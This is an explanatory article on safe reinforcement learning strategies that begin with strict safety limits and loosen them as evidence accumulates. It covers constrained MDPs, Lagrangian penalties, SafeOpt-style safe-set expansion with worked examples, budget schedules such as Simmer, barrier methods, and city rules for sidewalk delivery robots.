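# Starting training overly cautious and relaxing later as a safety strategy

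## What does it mean to start cautious and relax later?

Starting cautious and relaxing later is a way to manage risk in a system that learns. The people responsible for it first set stricter limits than they expect safety to require in the end, then loosen them as they gather evidence that the system behaves safely. Engineers use this approach to train robots and other controllers, fine-tune models from a trusted starting point, and release AI models in stages. Most of the exact definitions and all of the theorems come from reinforcement learning, so this section begins with terms from that field.

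### Learning under a safety budget

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the system takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The system chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to make actions with good results more likely. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, such as a single delivery. At first the system doesn't know what works, so it has to explore, which can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks for research on this problem, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and could hit someone working nearby.

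An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something dangerous happens, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind those robot tasks, points out that designers can't work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. The system learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing at all if it is too severe. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

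Ray and colleagues therefore proposed, as the standard formalism for the field, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999. A CMDP keeps danger in a separate account. Besides its reward, every step carries a cost, for instance 1 if the robot touches something it should avoid and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns in an average episode and C(π) for its average total cost. The learning problem is then:

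maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A person chooses the number d, which is called the safety budget or cost limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) sets it at 25 per episode in its main benchmark tests. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that would permit an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The feasible region is the set of all policies that stay within the budget. A constraint violation is an episode, or a policy, whose cost exceeds the budget.

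The limit applies to an average, so a policy inside the feasible region can still exceed it in single episodes. This is too lenient for some dangers. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One mistake breaks the glass, even if the average stays under the limit. For such tasks, the paper defines a stricter version of the problem in which every step has to stay under its own limit.

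The most common way to solve a CMDP turns the constraint back into a penalty but lets the size of the penalty move. The penalty weight is called the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and training looks for the policy that maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). After each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Suppose that d is 25 and η is 0.01. A batch with an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and a batch with an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.10 (though never below zero). In the car example, λ is a collision fine that keeps rising until the collision rate falls to the accepted level. A fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never moves, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show for the related problem of training policies to withstand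 corrupted inputs. The penalised problem and the constrained one have the same solution only under a condition, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states: at least one policy must be strictly safe, with some room to spare below the limit.

The multiplier rises only after costs have gone over budget. Belouadah and colleagues describe the resulting lag, in which behaviour is unsafe while λ is small and excessively restrained once λ has grown large. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, had already traced violations during training to this kind of oscillation and overshoot. When λ starts small, the standard method crosses the limit before correcting for it. A cautious start is an attempt to approach the limit from the safe side.

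### The four parts of a scheme

This strategy needs an adjustable caution setting that makes the system more restrained, and a starting value stricter than the one its designers hope to end with. It also needs evidence that permits loosening, and a rule for when to loosen, when to stop and when to go back. For example, a delivery robot might start with a speed cap of 3 miles per hour. The operator raises the cap to 4 after 1,000 trips without a collision, and returns it to 3 after any injury.

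Some cities have written rules that roughly follow this pattern, though with gaps. The City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* asks companies to keep robots to about 5 miles per hour on sidewalks and to begin with no more than 12 at a time, a number that will rise gradually "if the experiment progresses safely". Companies must be able to lock down and remove the robots if a safety concern arises. The limit on fleet size loosens while the speed limit stays the same, and the city's page gives no figure for what counts as safe progress.

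San Francisco was more exact about evidence. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) capped robots' speed at 3 miles per hour and required a human operator within 30 feet. Smart Cities Dive reported accompanying limits of three robots per company and nine citywide. Permits lasted at most 180 days. To get a 90-day extension, a company had to submit its test data and describe every incident that affected public safety. A breach that created a significant risk to the public meant immediate revocation and no future permits. Good results could earn a company more time, but the ordinance contained no step by which a clean record would raise the speed cap or remove the operator requirement. It therefore had a strict start, good evidence and a way to withdraw permission, but very little relaxation.

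An algorithm can contain all four parts. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) use the safety budget as the caution setting. Their method, Simmer, starts training with a very strict budget and moves towards the intended one. After each round, it compares the observed safety cost with the current budget. If the cost is well below the budget, the budget can go up; if the two are close, it stays or rises; if the cost is well above, it comes down. Sootla and colleagues object that a relaxation schedule fixed in advance, though simpler, cannot react when violations occur.

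The researchers started strict because, in their own experiments, lower budgets usually went with smaller bursts of cost. They don't know why, but they hypothesize that a policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that this early lesson keeps the bursts small. They also have to assume that the task remains solvable at every budget along the way, an assumption a designer could easily violate by starting too strict.

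### Safe while learning, and safe afterwards

"Safe" can mean that the system avoids harm while it learns, or that learning ends with a safe system. People often treat these as the same. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them using the sequence of policies that training produces, one after each update. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to lie in the feasible region, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to lie there.

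*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that reinforcement learning has traditionally overlooked how a policy behaves while it is still learning. This is reasonable in a virtual environment, where a restart is always possible. Ray and colleagues measured both the final policy and its behaviour during training. They trained several algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with three random seeds each, and scored the results relative to PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignored the costs and whose score was set at 1.0 on every measure. Two of the other algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, used a moving λ. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smaller final violation (0.018 against 0.026) but the higher average cost over the whole of training (0.265 against 0.245). These gaps are small and come from only three seeds, so the ranking itself deserves little weight.

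A newer benchmark shows a much wider gap between safety during training and safety at the end. On the Humanoid Velocity task, *CRAX* (2026) reports that every method except one exceeded the budget during training, but all of them satisfied it at the end, so the final scores alone would make them all look safe. For one algorithm, P3O, the average overshoot during training was larger than the budget itself.

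A cautious start chiefly serves safety during training. Simmer's budget ends at the same target that a less careful method would use from the start, and the final policy has to meet that target either way. The strategy is therefore much less useful when mistakes during training hurt nobody. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) permits violations in the simulator but requires safe exploration once the system is learning in the real world. Some methods, such as the one in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), even start with looser limits and tighten them later, on the grounds that strict limits at the outset can keep a system from finding good behaviour. It is uncertain how often systems will need to learn in the real world, but Ray and colleagues expected more training to move there because simulators would be inadequate for very complex systems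 and for tasks that involve people.

Scheduling the budget can still affect the end result. Sootla and colleagues report that it can stabilise training and improve performance when the constraint applies to an average. But they think an agent that learns without a model of its environment will almost certainly visit unsafe regions, and that the realistic goal is fewer violations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, concludes that policies trained under constraints may still propose unsafe actions, so something has to check those actions while the machine is running.

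### Where the caution sits

In Simmer, the caution comes from the training constraint. The policy begins with no special knowledge, and a strict budget pushes it towards restraint as it learns. It can still exceed the budget before it has learned to meet it.

Caution can instead come from the starting policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a conservative, mediocre baseline policy obtained from existing data or a simulator. Its algorithm, SOOPER, then lets a new policy act in the real environment. At each step, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the new policy took the next action and the baseline then took over. If the total is under the budget, the new policy acts. Otherwise the baseline does. The estimate is deliberately high at first because the algorithm knows little about its environment,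 and it falls as data accumulate, which automatically gives the new policy more freedom. The protection depends on the baseline, which Wendl and colleagues have to assume stays within the budget in every version of the environment that their prior knowledge allows.

The delivery-robot rules apply caution to how the robots are used. They restrict where the robots go, how fast they move, how many run at once and who stands nearby, and they may leave the policy unchanged. The staged release of AI models works the same way. Such limits need no access to the training process, and they reduce the harm that even a bad policy can do, but people have to enforce them. A developer can combine them with caution in training. *Physical AI* notes that constrained learning reduces both the number of unsafe proposals and the reliance on intervention at run time.

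### Reliability and cost

Wherever the caution is applied, the strategy raises two questions. The first is whether a system that starts inside the region known to be safe stays safe as it expands step by step. Zhao and colleagues describe a family of methods that maintain a set of policies known to be safe and enlarge it only when there is enough information to confirm that the larger set still lies within the feasible region. The reliability of these methods depends almost entirely on what counts as enough information. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode with high probability, but the proof relies on three conditions that may all fail to hold exactly for a real robot: the safe baseline, random disturbances of a particular form, and known bounds on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change between similar situations.

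The other question is how much reward is lost to caution. The usual measure is regret, which is the reward the best safe policy would have earned minus what the current policy earned, summed over episodes. The comparison has to be with the best *safe* policy because obeying the safety limit itself reduces reward. In Ray and colleagues' tests, PPO-Lagrangian earned only 0.24 of the reward that unconstrained PPO did, but that shortfall combines the reward lost by obeying the limit with any lost through restraint beyond it. Only restraint beyond the limit, called over-conservatism, counts against a cautious start. There is reason to expect some, since Zhao and colleagues judge that methods which expand from a safe initial policy explore more conservatively than methods which rely on detailed prior knowledge of what is safe, and that these in turn are generally more conservative than methods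 which tolerate violations during training.

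## How does an algorithm move outward from what it knows to be safe?

Much of the work on enlarging a safe set step by step builds on SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015. SafeOpt tunes the settings of a machine, such as the top speed of a robot, by testing one setting after another on the machine itself. In the original version, a setting counted as safe if its performance stayed above a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated safety from performance, because a controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot and break a limit on its inputs. In their version, each test of a setting x returns a performance score f(x) and one or more safety values g(x). The problem is:

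maximise f(x) subject to g(x) ≥ 0

The safety value might be the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during the test. A higher value is safer, whereas the costs in a CMDP had to stay below a limit. The requirement covers every setting the algorithm tries, including the ones it later rejects.

### Certifying a setting that nobody has tried

The algorithm needs a safe starting set, meaning at least one setting that people know is safe before learning begins. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that engineers can often find such a setting from a simulation or from their knowledge of the machine, though the setting may perform badly.

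The algorithm then builds a Gaussian process from the test results. This statistical model predicts the safety value at every setting, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the settings the machine has tried. Subtracting the margin from the prediction gives a lower bound, l(x), and adding it gives an upper bound, u(x). The lower bound serves as the pessimistic estimate.

The algorithm also needs an assumption about how abruptly danger can set in. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance between two settings. SafeOpt certifies an untried setting x′ if some setting x in the current safe set satisfies:

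l(x) − L × |x′ − x| ≥ 0

Under this rule, the safety value at x′ would not be below the threshold even if it fell at the maximum rate, L, from x to x′. If there are several safety values, x′ must meet this condition for each one.

Suppose a robot travels at 0.5 metres per second (m/s), with a threshold of 0 and L = 2, and measurements contain no noise, so the lower bound at a tested speed is the measured value. At 0.5 m/s the robot measures a safety value of 1.0. The value can fall by at most 2 for each extra m/s, so it can't drop below 0 before 1.0 m/s, and the rule certifies every speed up to there. The robot tries 1.0 m/s and measures 0.6, which certifies another 0.3 m/s, up to 1.3. There it measures 0.3, which certifies speeds up to 1.45. The steps shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.15 m/s as the robot approaches danger because the measurements and L determine each step, without a schedule written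 in advance.

Setting L too high wastes time and may leave good settings unexplored. With L = 4, the first measurement certifies speeds only up to 0.75 m/s, so the robot needs more tests to cover the same range. Setting L too low removes the protection altogether. With L = 0.5, the same measurement certifies speeds up to 2.5 m/s. That certificate is wrong, because later measurements show the value falling by 0.8 per m/s between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, and by 1.0 per m/s between 1.0 and 1.3 m/s. If it kept falling at the second rate, it would cross the threshold at 1.6 m/s. A test at 1.0 m/s would expose the mistake, but a robot relying on L = 0.5 could skip that test and go straight to 2.5 m/s.

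### Why each enlargement is safe

The proof of safety is an induction. It shows that the starting set is safe, and then that enlarging a safe set by the rule always gives another safe set. The starting set is safe by assumption. Now suppose that every setting in the current set is safe. The algorithm tests only settings in that set, so its next test does no harm. If the rule then admits x′ because of its distance from x, it follows that:

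g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L × |x′ − x| ≥ l(x) − L × |x′ − x| ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from the definition of L. The second holds because the lower bound is no higher than the true value, and the third is the certification rule. The enlarged set is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to the next enlargement.

Everything depends on L being large enough and on the bounds containing the true values. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the bounds hold at every setting and after every test, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm multiplies the model's standard deviation by:

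B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

σ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the tests so far could have provided about the unknown functions. B is an upper limit on how irregular those functions are by the model's standards. A person chooses δ, and a value of 0.05 gives at least a 95% chance that the entire run contains no unsafe test. Reducing δ to 0.01 raises ln(1/δ) only from 3.0 to 4.6, so extra confidence requires fairly little additional caution. A wrong B is more serious because the theorem assumes that B is correct, and the 95% doesn't account for the chance that the designers misjudged it.

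The version of SafeOpt in the proof never removes a setting from its safe set. After each test, it keeps only the overlap between the new bounds and the old ones, so the bounds can tighten but never widen. Unlike the delivery-robot operator in the previous section's example, it has no rule for going back. It doesn't need one if the proof's assumptions are true, but if they are false, it may keep a dangerous setting in the safe set.

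### What to test next, and how far the search can go

Testing every certified setting would be slow, so SafeOpt concentrates on two groups. Expanders are settings where a good result would certify new settings as safe. In the speed example, a second test at 0.5 m/s couldn't certify any new speeds, but for all the robot knows, the value at 1.0 m/s could be as high as 2.0, which would certify speeds up to 2.0 m/s. Maximisers are settings that might perform best, because their upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound found so far. SafeOpt tests whichever setting in the two groups has the widest gap between its bounds. In practice, it usually explores the edge of the safe set first and refines the best settings later.

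StageOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2018) makes that division explicit by enlarging the safe set in one phase and optimising performance in another. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) object that the width of the bounds only indirectly indicates how much a test would reveal. If some settings give much noisier measurements than others, for example, testing the most uncertain setting may reveal little. Their method instead chooses the test that should reveal the most about whether some other setting is safe.

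However well an algorithm chooses its tests, it can promise to find only what lies within the reachable safe set. To define this set, imagine that the algorithm has learned the safety value of every setting in its starting set to within a small error ε. It can then add every x′ for which some x in the set satisfies:

g(x) − ε − L × |x′ − x| ≥ 0

The algorithm learns the values of the new settings to the same precision, applies the rule again, and continues until no new settings pass. The resulting set is the reachable safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, after a finite number of tests, their algorithm recommends a setting whose performance is within ε of the best in this set. Better safe settings may exist outside it, for instance beyond an unsafe gap.

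The reachable safe set depends on L as well as on the machine. Suppose the robot's speed dial moves in steps of 0.1 m/s, and the safety value falls linearly from each of the three measurements to the next, then to 0 at 1.6 m/s. With perfect measurements and L = 2, the robot can reach 1.5 m/s, where the value of 0.1 is too low to certify another step. With L = 4, it stops at 1.3 m/s, where the value of 0.3 certifies only another 0.075 m/s. Both values of L keep the robot safe, but the more cautious L = 4 permanently rules out 1.4 and 1.5 m/s.

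### Replacing L with the model, and a test on a drone

Bottero and colleagues describe L as difficult to tune, and Berkenkamp and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Their practical version certifies a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound for it is at or above the threshold. The safety proof still holds because it requires only a valid lower bound. It is harder to prove that this version eventually explores everything it could reach. Bottero and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, defining the reachable safe set using only the Gaussian process.

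A Gaussian process still contains an assumption about steepness in its lengthscale, which determines how far apart two settings can be and still have similar values. A lengthscale that is too long has much the same effect as an L that is too small, because the model's bounds become too narrow at settings far from any test. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their lengthscales before the experiments. A common alternative is to estimate them from the data during the search, but this can produce bounds that don't contain the true function.

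The researchers tested the method on a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, which had to move 1 metre in each 5-second test. The algorithm tuned two numbers that control how the drone reacts to errors in its position and speed. The researchers deliberately let it choose from a range that included values certain to cause a crash. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly, and the safety constraint ruled out controllers that did significantly worse. Over 30 tests, the algorithm found a fast, smooth controller without trying any that fell below this threshold. It first tested values close to the starting ones, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best region. In another experiment, with a more complex controller and separate safety constraints, it stopped at the edge of the region it could certify as safe. When the researchers removed the safety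 constraint, the algorithm searched a larger area and eventually tried an unsafe setting.

The drone's clean record is better evidence for the practical method than for the theorem. The researchers set the multiplier on the standard deviation to 2 because the value in the proof can be too conservative for experiments. They say a constant multiplier roughly limits the chance of failure in each test rather than over the whole series.

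### Getting there and getting back

SafeOpt can test any certified setting next, whatever it tested before. A robot exploring a landscape, however, has to travel to each place, and each move affects where it can go later. The floor of a crater may be flat, but a rover that drives in may be unable to climb out.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this situation. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, works with states, such as positions on a map, in place of settings. It adds a state to the safe set only if:

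- the state passes the certification rule;
- the agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set;
- the agent can return from it to that set, in any number of steps, through states that have also passed the rule.

SafeMDP then picks the most uncertain expander, travels there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates its model. The starting set must also have a safe route between any two of its states, though a single state where the agent can stay put is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after a finite number of measurements it has found the whole reachable safe set to within the chosen precision. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and that the agent knows exactly where each action will take it, leaving only the safety values unknown.

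Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, based on real images, that contained a steep hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. They also tested versions that each lacked one component. Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety constraint, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. The rover therefore needed both. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

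### When actions have uncertain results

A real rover may skid, so even with a correct map, its exact destination can't be predicted. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SafeMDP requirements to random movement. An action is acceptable only if every place where the robot might land is safe and allows a return. The robot may also slip on the way back, so the algorithm repeatedly removes states from which a slip could carry the robot somewhere without a safe way back, until none remain. The method still requires the probability of each result, and the designers still have to choose L or suitable settings for the Gaussian process.

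In 80 simulated trials across eight landscapes, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. The researchers' method, S.S. Explorer, reached the goal every time without violating the safety threshold. They also tested an adapted version of GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that doesn't account for random movement. It succeeded in 35% of trials and violated the threshold in the other 65%. The slipping was extreme, but the result shows how much SafeMDP's guarantee depends on the assumption of predictable movement.

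In continuous spaces, where listing every state is impractical, Shinde and colleagues gave up the guarantee of a safe return. Over 425 runs, their method reached the goal 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the comparison method, and violated the threshold in 7% of runs, compared with 50%. They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen settings in the Gaussian process. They also tried a version that narrowed its margin of error by 1% whenever it ran out of places to explore, down to a fixed minimum. Success rose to 88% and violations to 10%. The additional violations are to be expected, since this version became less cautious without any new evidence that the next area was safe.

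The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda with a spatula attached. The arm had to cross a table by pushing between Pringles cans, which looked alike but contained different amounts of rock and packing foam. It had no advance information about which cans would slide and which would tip. In both arrangements that the researchers report, the arm reached the other side without tipping a can past the limit, while an arm that went straight to the goal knocked cans over. This is more a demonstration than a measurement of reliability, because it covers only two arrangements and the comparison arm made no attempt to avoid the cans. A larger simulated version, with 55 trials, provides better evidence. The method violated the limit in 4% of trials when it assumed a smaller amount of randomness and in none when it assumed slightly more, compared with 51% for the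 comparison method. Assuming more randomness also reduced the method's success rate from 82% to 76%.

### When the robot doesn't know how it moves

S.S. Explorer works when the odds of each movement are known. For a drone in unfamiliar air currents, even those odds may be unknown, and if the drone is already flying, nobody can put it back at the start after each attempt. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case. Its method keeps every model of the drone's motion that is consistent with the data so far. A plan is acceptable only if, under all of these models, it obeys every constraint and ends in a set of states known to be safe. Early on, when many models are plausible, few plans pass. As data rule out models, more plans pass and the drone can move more freely.

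A drone with an uncertain model may not reach the place where it is meant to collect data. The method therefore chooses a safe plan that would visit an informative place under at least one plausible model. If the drone gets there, it collects the data. If it ends up somewhere else, the gap between the predicted path and the real one still gives information about how the drone moves.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the drone obeys its constraints at all times, and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the drone can use essentially every safe policy that connects to the ones it started with, up to a tolerance that depends on the noise. The assumptions are demanding. The constraints must be known, along with limits on the noise and on the irregularity of the drone's motion. The controller also needs a starting region where, under every plausible model, it can keep the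 drone indefinitely and steer it between any two states.

Prajapat and colleagues built a practical algorithm, SageDynX, that learns about the system's motion only where this could improve performance. It always keeps a safe route back to the starting region but rarely has to use it. They tested it in simulation on a drone following a heart-shaped path and on a racing car, with ten random seeds for each. They compared it with two other methods, one that did no learning and one that, like StageOpt, explored first and pursued the task afterwards. SageDynX's total shortfall in performance, measured against a controller given the true motion, was about a tenth of either method's. The method that explored first lost a great deal of performance during the 500 or 1,000 steps of exploration. The researchers acknowledge that their treatment of noise, which prepares for the worst case at every step,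 may be too conservative.

### Why the expansion stops

In all of these methods, better knowledge allows a larger safe area, and a larger safe area provides more data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies this loop directly. For each state and action, its model lists every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state–action pairs in which all the states satisfy the constraint and all the possible next states stay inside the zone. The method finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, explores it fully, and uses the data to remove impossible next states from the lists. It then recomputes the zone.

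Their analysis explains why every method in this section needs something like L. Once the safe zone is as large as the current model permits, it can grow only if the model is updated to rule out some possible outcome of an action outside it. All the data come from inside the zone, so however long the agent explores there, it can learn about actions outside only by assuming continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results.

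Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks, that the model's uncertainty never grows, and that the process ends in an equilibrium where neither can improve. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the process reaches equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The zone may still be smaller than the largest one that is truly safe, because safe experiments cannot always remove all the uncertainty. The proof covers environments without randomness and assumes that the initial model, however vague, includes the truth.

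Finding every possibility that the data rule out is computationally hard, so the practical algorithm uses a faster test that may miss some. This shouldn't make it less safe, because failing to rule out an impossible outcome only makes the agent more careful. In experiments on classic control tasks, the algorithm expanded the safe zone without a violation and reached equilibrium within a few rounds.

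### The cost of computation

A robot has to update its safe set in time to use it. The work needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data requires about a thousand times as much computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a much simpler algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, which estimates the safety value of a state as a weighted average of nearby measurements. The algorithm stores running totals for each state, and a new measurement changes only the totals within a fixed distance, so the work per measurement stays constant however much data the robot has collected.

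The algorithm uses essentially the same certification rule as SafeMDP and the same requirements that the agent be able to reach a state and return from it. The proof of safety is again an induction on the safe set. On artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without a safety violation.

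The simpler estimate averages over neighbouring states, which blurs the differences between them, so its margin of error has to include a term equal to L times the averaging distance. More data can't reduce that term. With L = 2 and an averaging distance of 0.1, the margin never falls below 0.2, so an average of 0.15 isn't enough by itself to certify a state as safe. A shorter averaging distance reduces the term but leaves fewer measurements to average.

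Murali and colleagues also assume a finite list of states, a known L and known results for every action. They treat problems with large or continuous spaces, where the policy has adjustable parameters, as a related field with its own methods.

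## How are budgets, penalties and interventions relaxed during training?

A neural-network policy can have millions of adjustable weights, and a single update can change its behavior in many situations. This makes it impractical to certify a set of policies as safe, as SafeOpt does for the settings of a machine. Researchers therefore relax something simpler during training, such as the safety budget, the weight of a penalty, or the rule for when a supervisor steps in. Most of these methods run a new policy without checking it first, measure how unsafe its behavior was, and then adjust the caution setting.

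### Raising the budget

Simmer, the method by Sootla and colleagues that starts with a strict budget and loosens it, gives the policy the budget left in the current episode as an extra input. This number starts at d, and the cost of each step reduces it. The episode is within budget as long as the number stays at or above zero.

The policy needs this input because the right action can depend on costs already incurred. Suppose two routes to a goal cross in the middle of a hazardous area. A robot that follows either route to the end stays within budget, but one that takes the costlier first half of one route and then the costlier second half of the other exceeds it. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever way it came, so a policy that receives only the position can't base its choice of exit on how much of the budget is left.

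The extra input also makes the budget easy to change. To raise it from 10 to 15, the algorithm sets that input to 15 at the start of each episode and keeps training the same network.

Sootla and colleagues built two versions that adjust the budget automatically. One uses a PI controller, a standard device in industrial control. A designer writes a schedule of rising reference budgets. After each round of training, the controller subtracts the observed cost from the reference budget to get an error, e, and changes the actual budget by:

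K × e + Kᵢ × (sum of recent errors)

The main test of this version used K = 0.01 and Kᵢ = 0.005. If the reference budget is 20 and the observed cost is 12, e is 8. If the recent errors, including this one, add up to 30, the budget rises by 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. If the cost is 60 instead, e is −40, and with a sum of −10 the budget falls by 0.45. The sum lets the controller respond to a long run of small overshoots, which would barely change the budget through the first term alone. But when the researchers made Kᵢ large, the budget changed aggressively, and the controller later got stuck at its limits and could no longer react properly to violations.

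Instead of a timetable, the other version uses Q-learning, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn when to switch between budgets on a list the designers supply. The algorithm can move at most one place up or down the list after each round. It earns 1 or 2 points for a choice that fits Simmer's basic rule and loses 1 for any other. For example, when the cost is well above the budget, moving down earns 2 points, while staying or moving up loses 1.

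The researchers tested both versions on a pendulum that had to swing upright without passing through a forbidden arc, with a limit that applied to every episode. After an initial burst of violations, both versions had few unsafe episodes, far fewer than the same learning algorithm with a constant budget. The PI controller did better, but it had the advantage of a human-written schedule. When the limit applied only to the average cost, giving the policy its remaining budget was almost enough by itself to prevent violations on this task, so the automatic controllers could add little.

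For the harder Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues used a fixed schedule, although they object to such schedules. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in increments of 5, training for about 10.6 million steps at each level. They applied this schedule to PID Lagrangian, Stooke and colleagues' improved version of the moving penalty weight λ, and compared it with the same method at a constant budget of 25. In the table, the cost rate is the average cost per 100 steps over the whole of training, and the reward is the average at the end.

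| Task | Cost rate, rising budget | Cost rate, constant budget | Reward, rising budget | Reward, constant budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 1.77 | 2.51 | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| PointButton | 1.83 | 2.56 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| PointPush | 1.77 | 2.28 | 10.3 | 10.5 |
| CarGoal | 1.78 | 2.55 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| CarButton | 1.81 | 2.55 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| CarPush | 1.44 | 2.01 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The rising budget reduced the cost rate by 22% to 30%. Final reward was similar on the three Point tasks, lower on CarGoal and higher on the other two Car tasks, though the results varied a lot between runs. The researchers tuned one of PID Lagrangian's constants separately for the two methods, so on at least some tasks the schedule wasn't the only difference.

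The schedule's lower average budget explains most of the reduction. Episodes in these tasks last 1,000 steps, so a constant budget of 25 allows a cost of 2.5 per 100 steps, which is close to what the constant-budget method incurred on most tasks. A schedule that spends equal time at 10, 15, 20 and 25 has an average budget of 17.5, or 1.75 per 100 steps, and most of Simmer's cost rates are close to that. The schedule made training safer by allowing less cost early on, but the final costs were similar, so there is little sign that it made the policy safer once the budget reached 25.

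Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method still produces an initial burst of violations, which they see no way to eliminate without further assumptions about the environment. They also acknowledge that it needs more data, because it effectively learns a series of safe policies, one for each budget. In the Safety Gym tests, training ran for more than 30 million steps under stricter limits before the full budget applied.

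### A penalty that grows near the limit

Barrier methods leave the budget alone and make it increasingly expensive to approach. They replace the constrained problem with:

maximise R(π) + (1/t) × log(d − C(π))

The safety margin is d − C(π). As it shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so no amount of reward can compensate for reaching the limit. The number t sets how far from the limit the barrier starts to affect the policy.

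Suppose the budget is 25 and each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward. The barrier penalty rises by 1/(t × margin) per unit of cost, where the margin is the unused budget. The policy settles where this rate equals 2, which gives a margin of 1/(2t). With t = 0.1, the margin is 5 and the policy stops at a cost of 20. With t = 1 it stops at 24.5, and with t = 10 at 24.95. In classical optimisation, an interior-point method solves the problem for a small t, raises t, and solves it again starting from the previous solution. The solutions follow a curve, called the central path, from well inside the feasible region to its edge. Raising t is therefore a relaxation schedule in which 1/t sets the level of caution.

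In *IPO*, Liu, Ding and Liu (2019) brought this barrier to reinforcement learning by adding it to PPO. Their algorithm, Interior-point Policy Optimization, keeps t fixed throughout a run, so the barrier is not gradually relaxed. They chose t by binary search over several runs, using their observation that a larger t gives higher reward and higher cost but slower learning. Another disadvantage of a large t, according to Belouadah and colleagues, is that the penalty becomes very steep close to the limit.

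Liu and colleagues prove that the barrier lowers reward by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. In the example above, the loss is exactly 1/t, which is 10 units of reward when t = 0.1 and 0.1 units when t = 10. The proof assumes that if small changes can't improve a policy, it is the best policy overall. This is true of convex problems, but not of neural networks in general.

One of their experiments shows how a fixed barrier behaves when the budget is generous. An agent had to collect apples while hitting at most one bomb per episode on average. Even an untrained policy met this limit, hitting about 0.8. Under CPO, an older method that enforces the limit at each update, the average rose to about 1. Under IPO, it fell to about 0.25, with almost the same reward as PPO without any limit. The extra caution barely reduced reward here, but it would be over-conservative in a task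 where reward is more closely linked to the quantity being limited.

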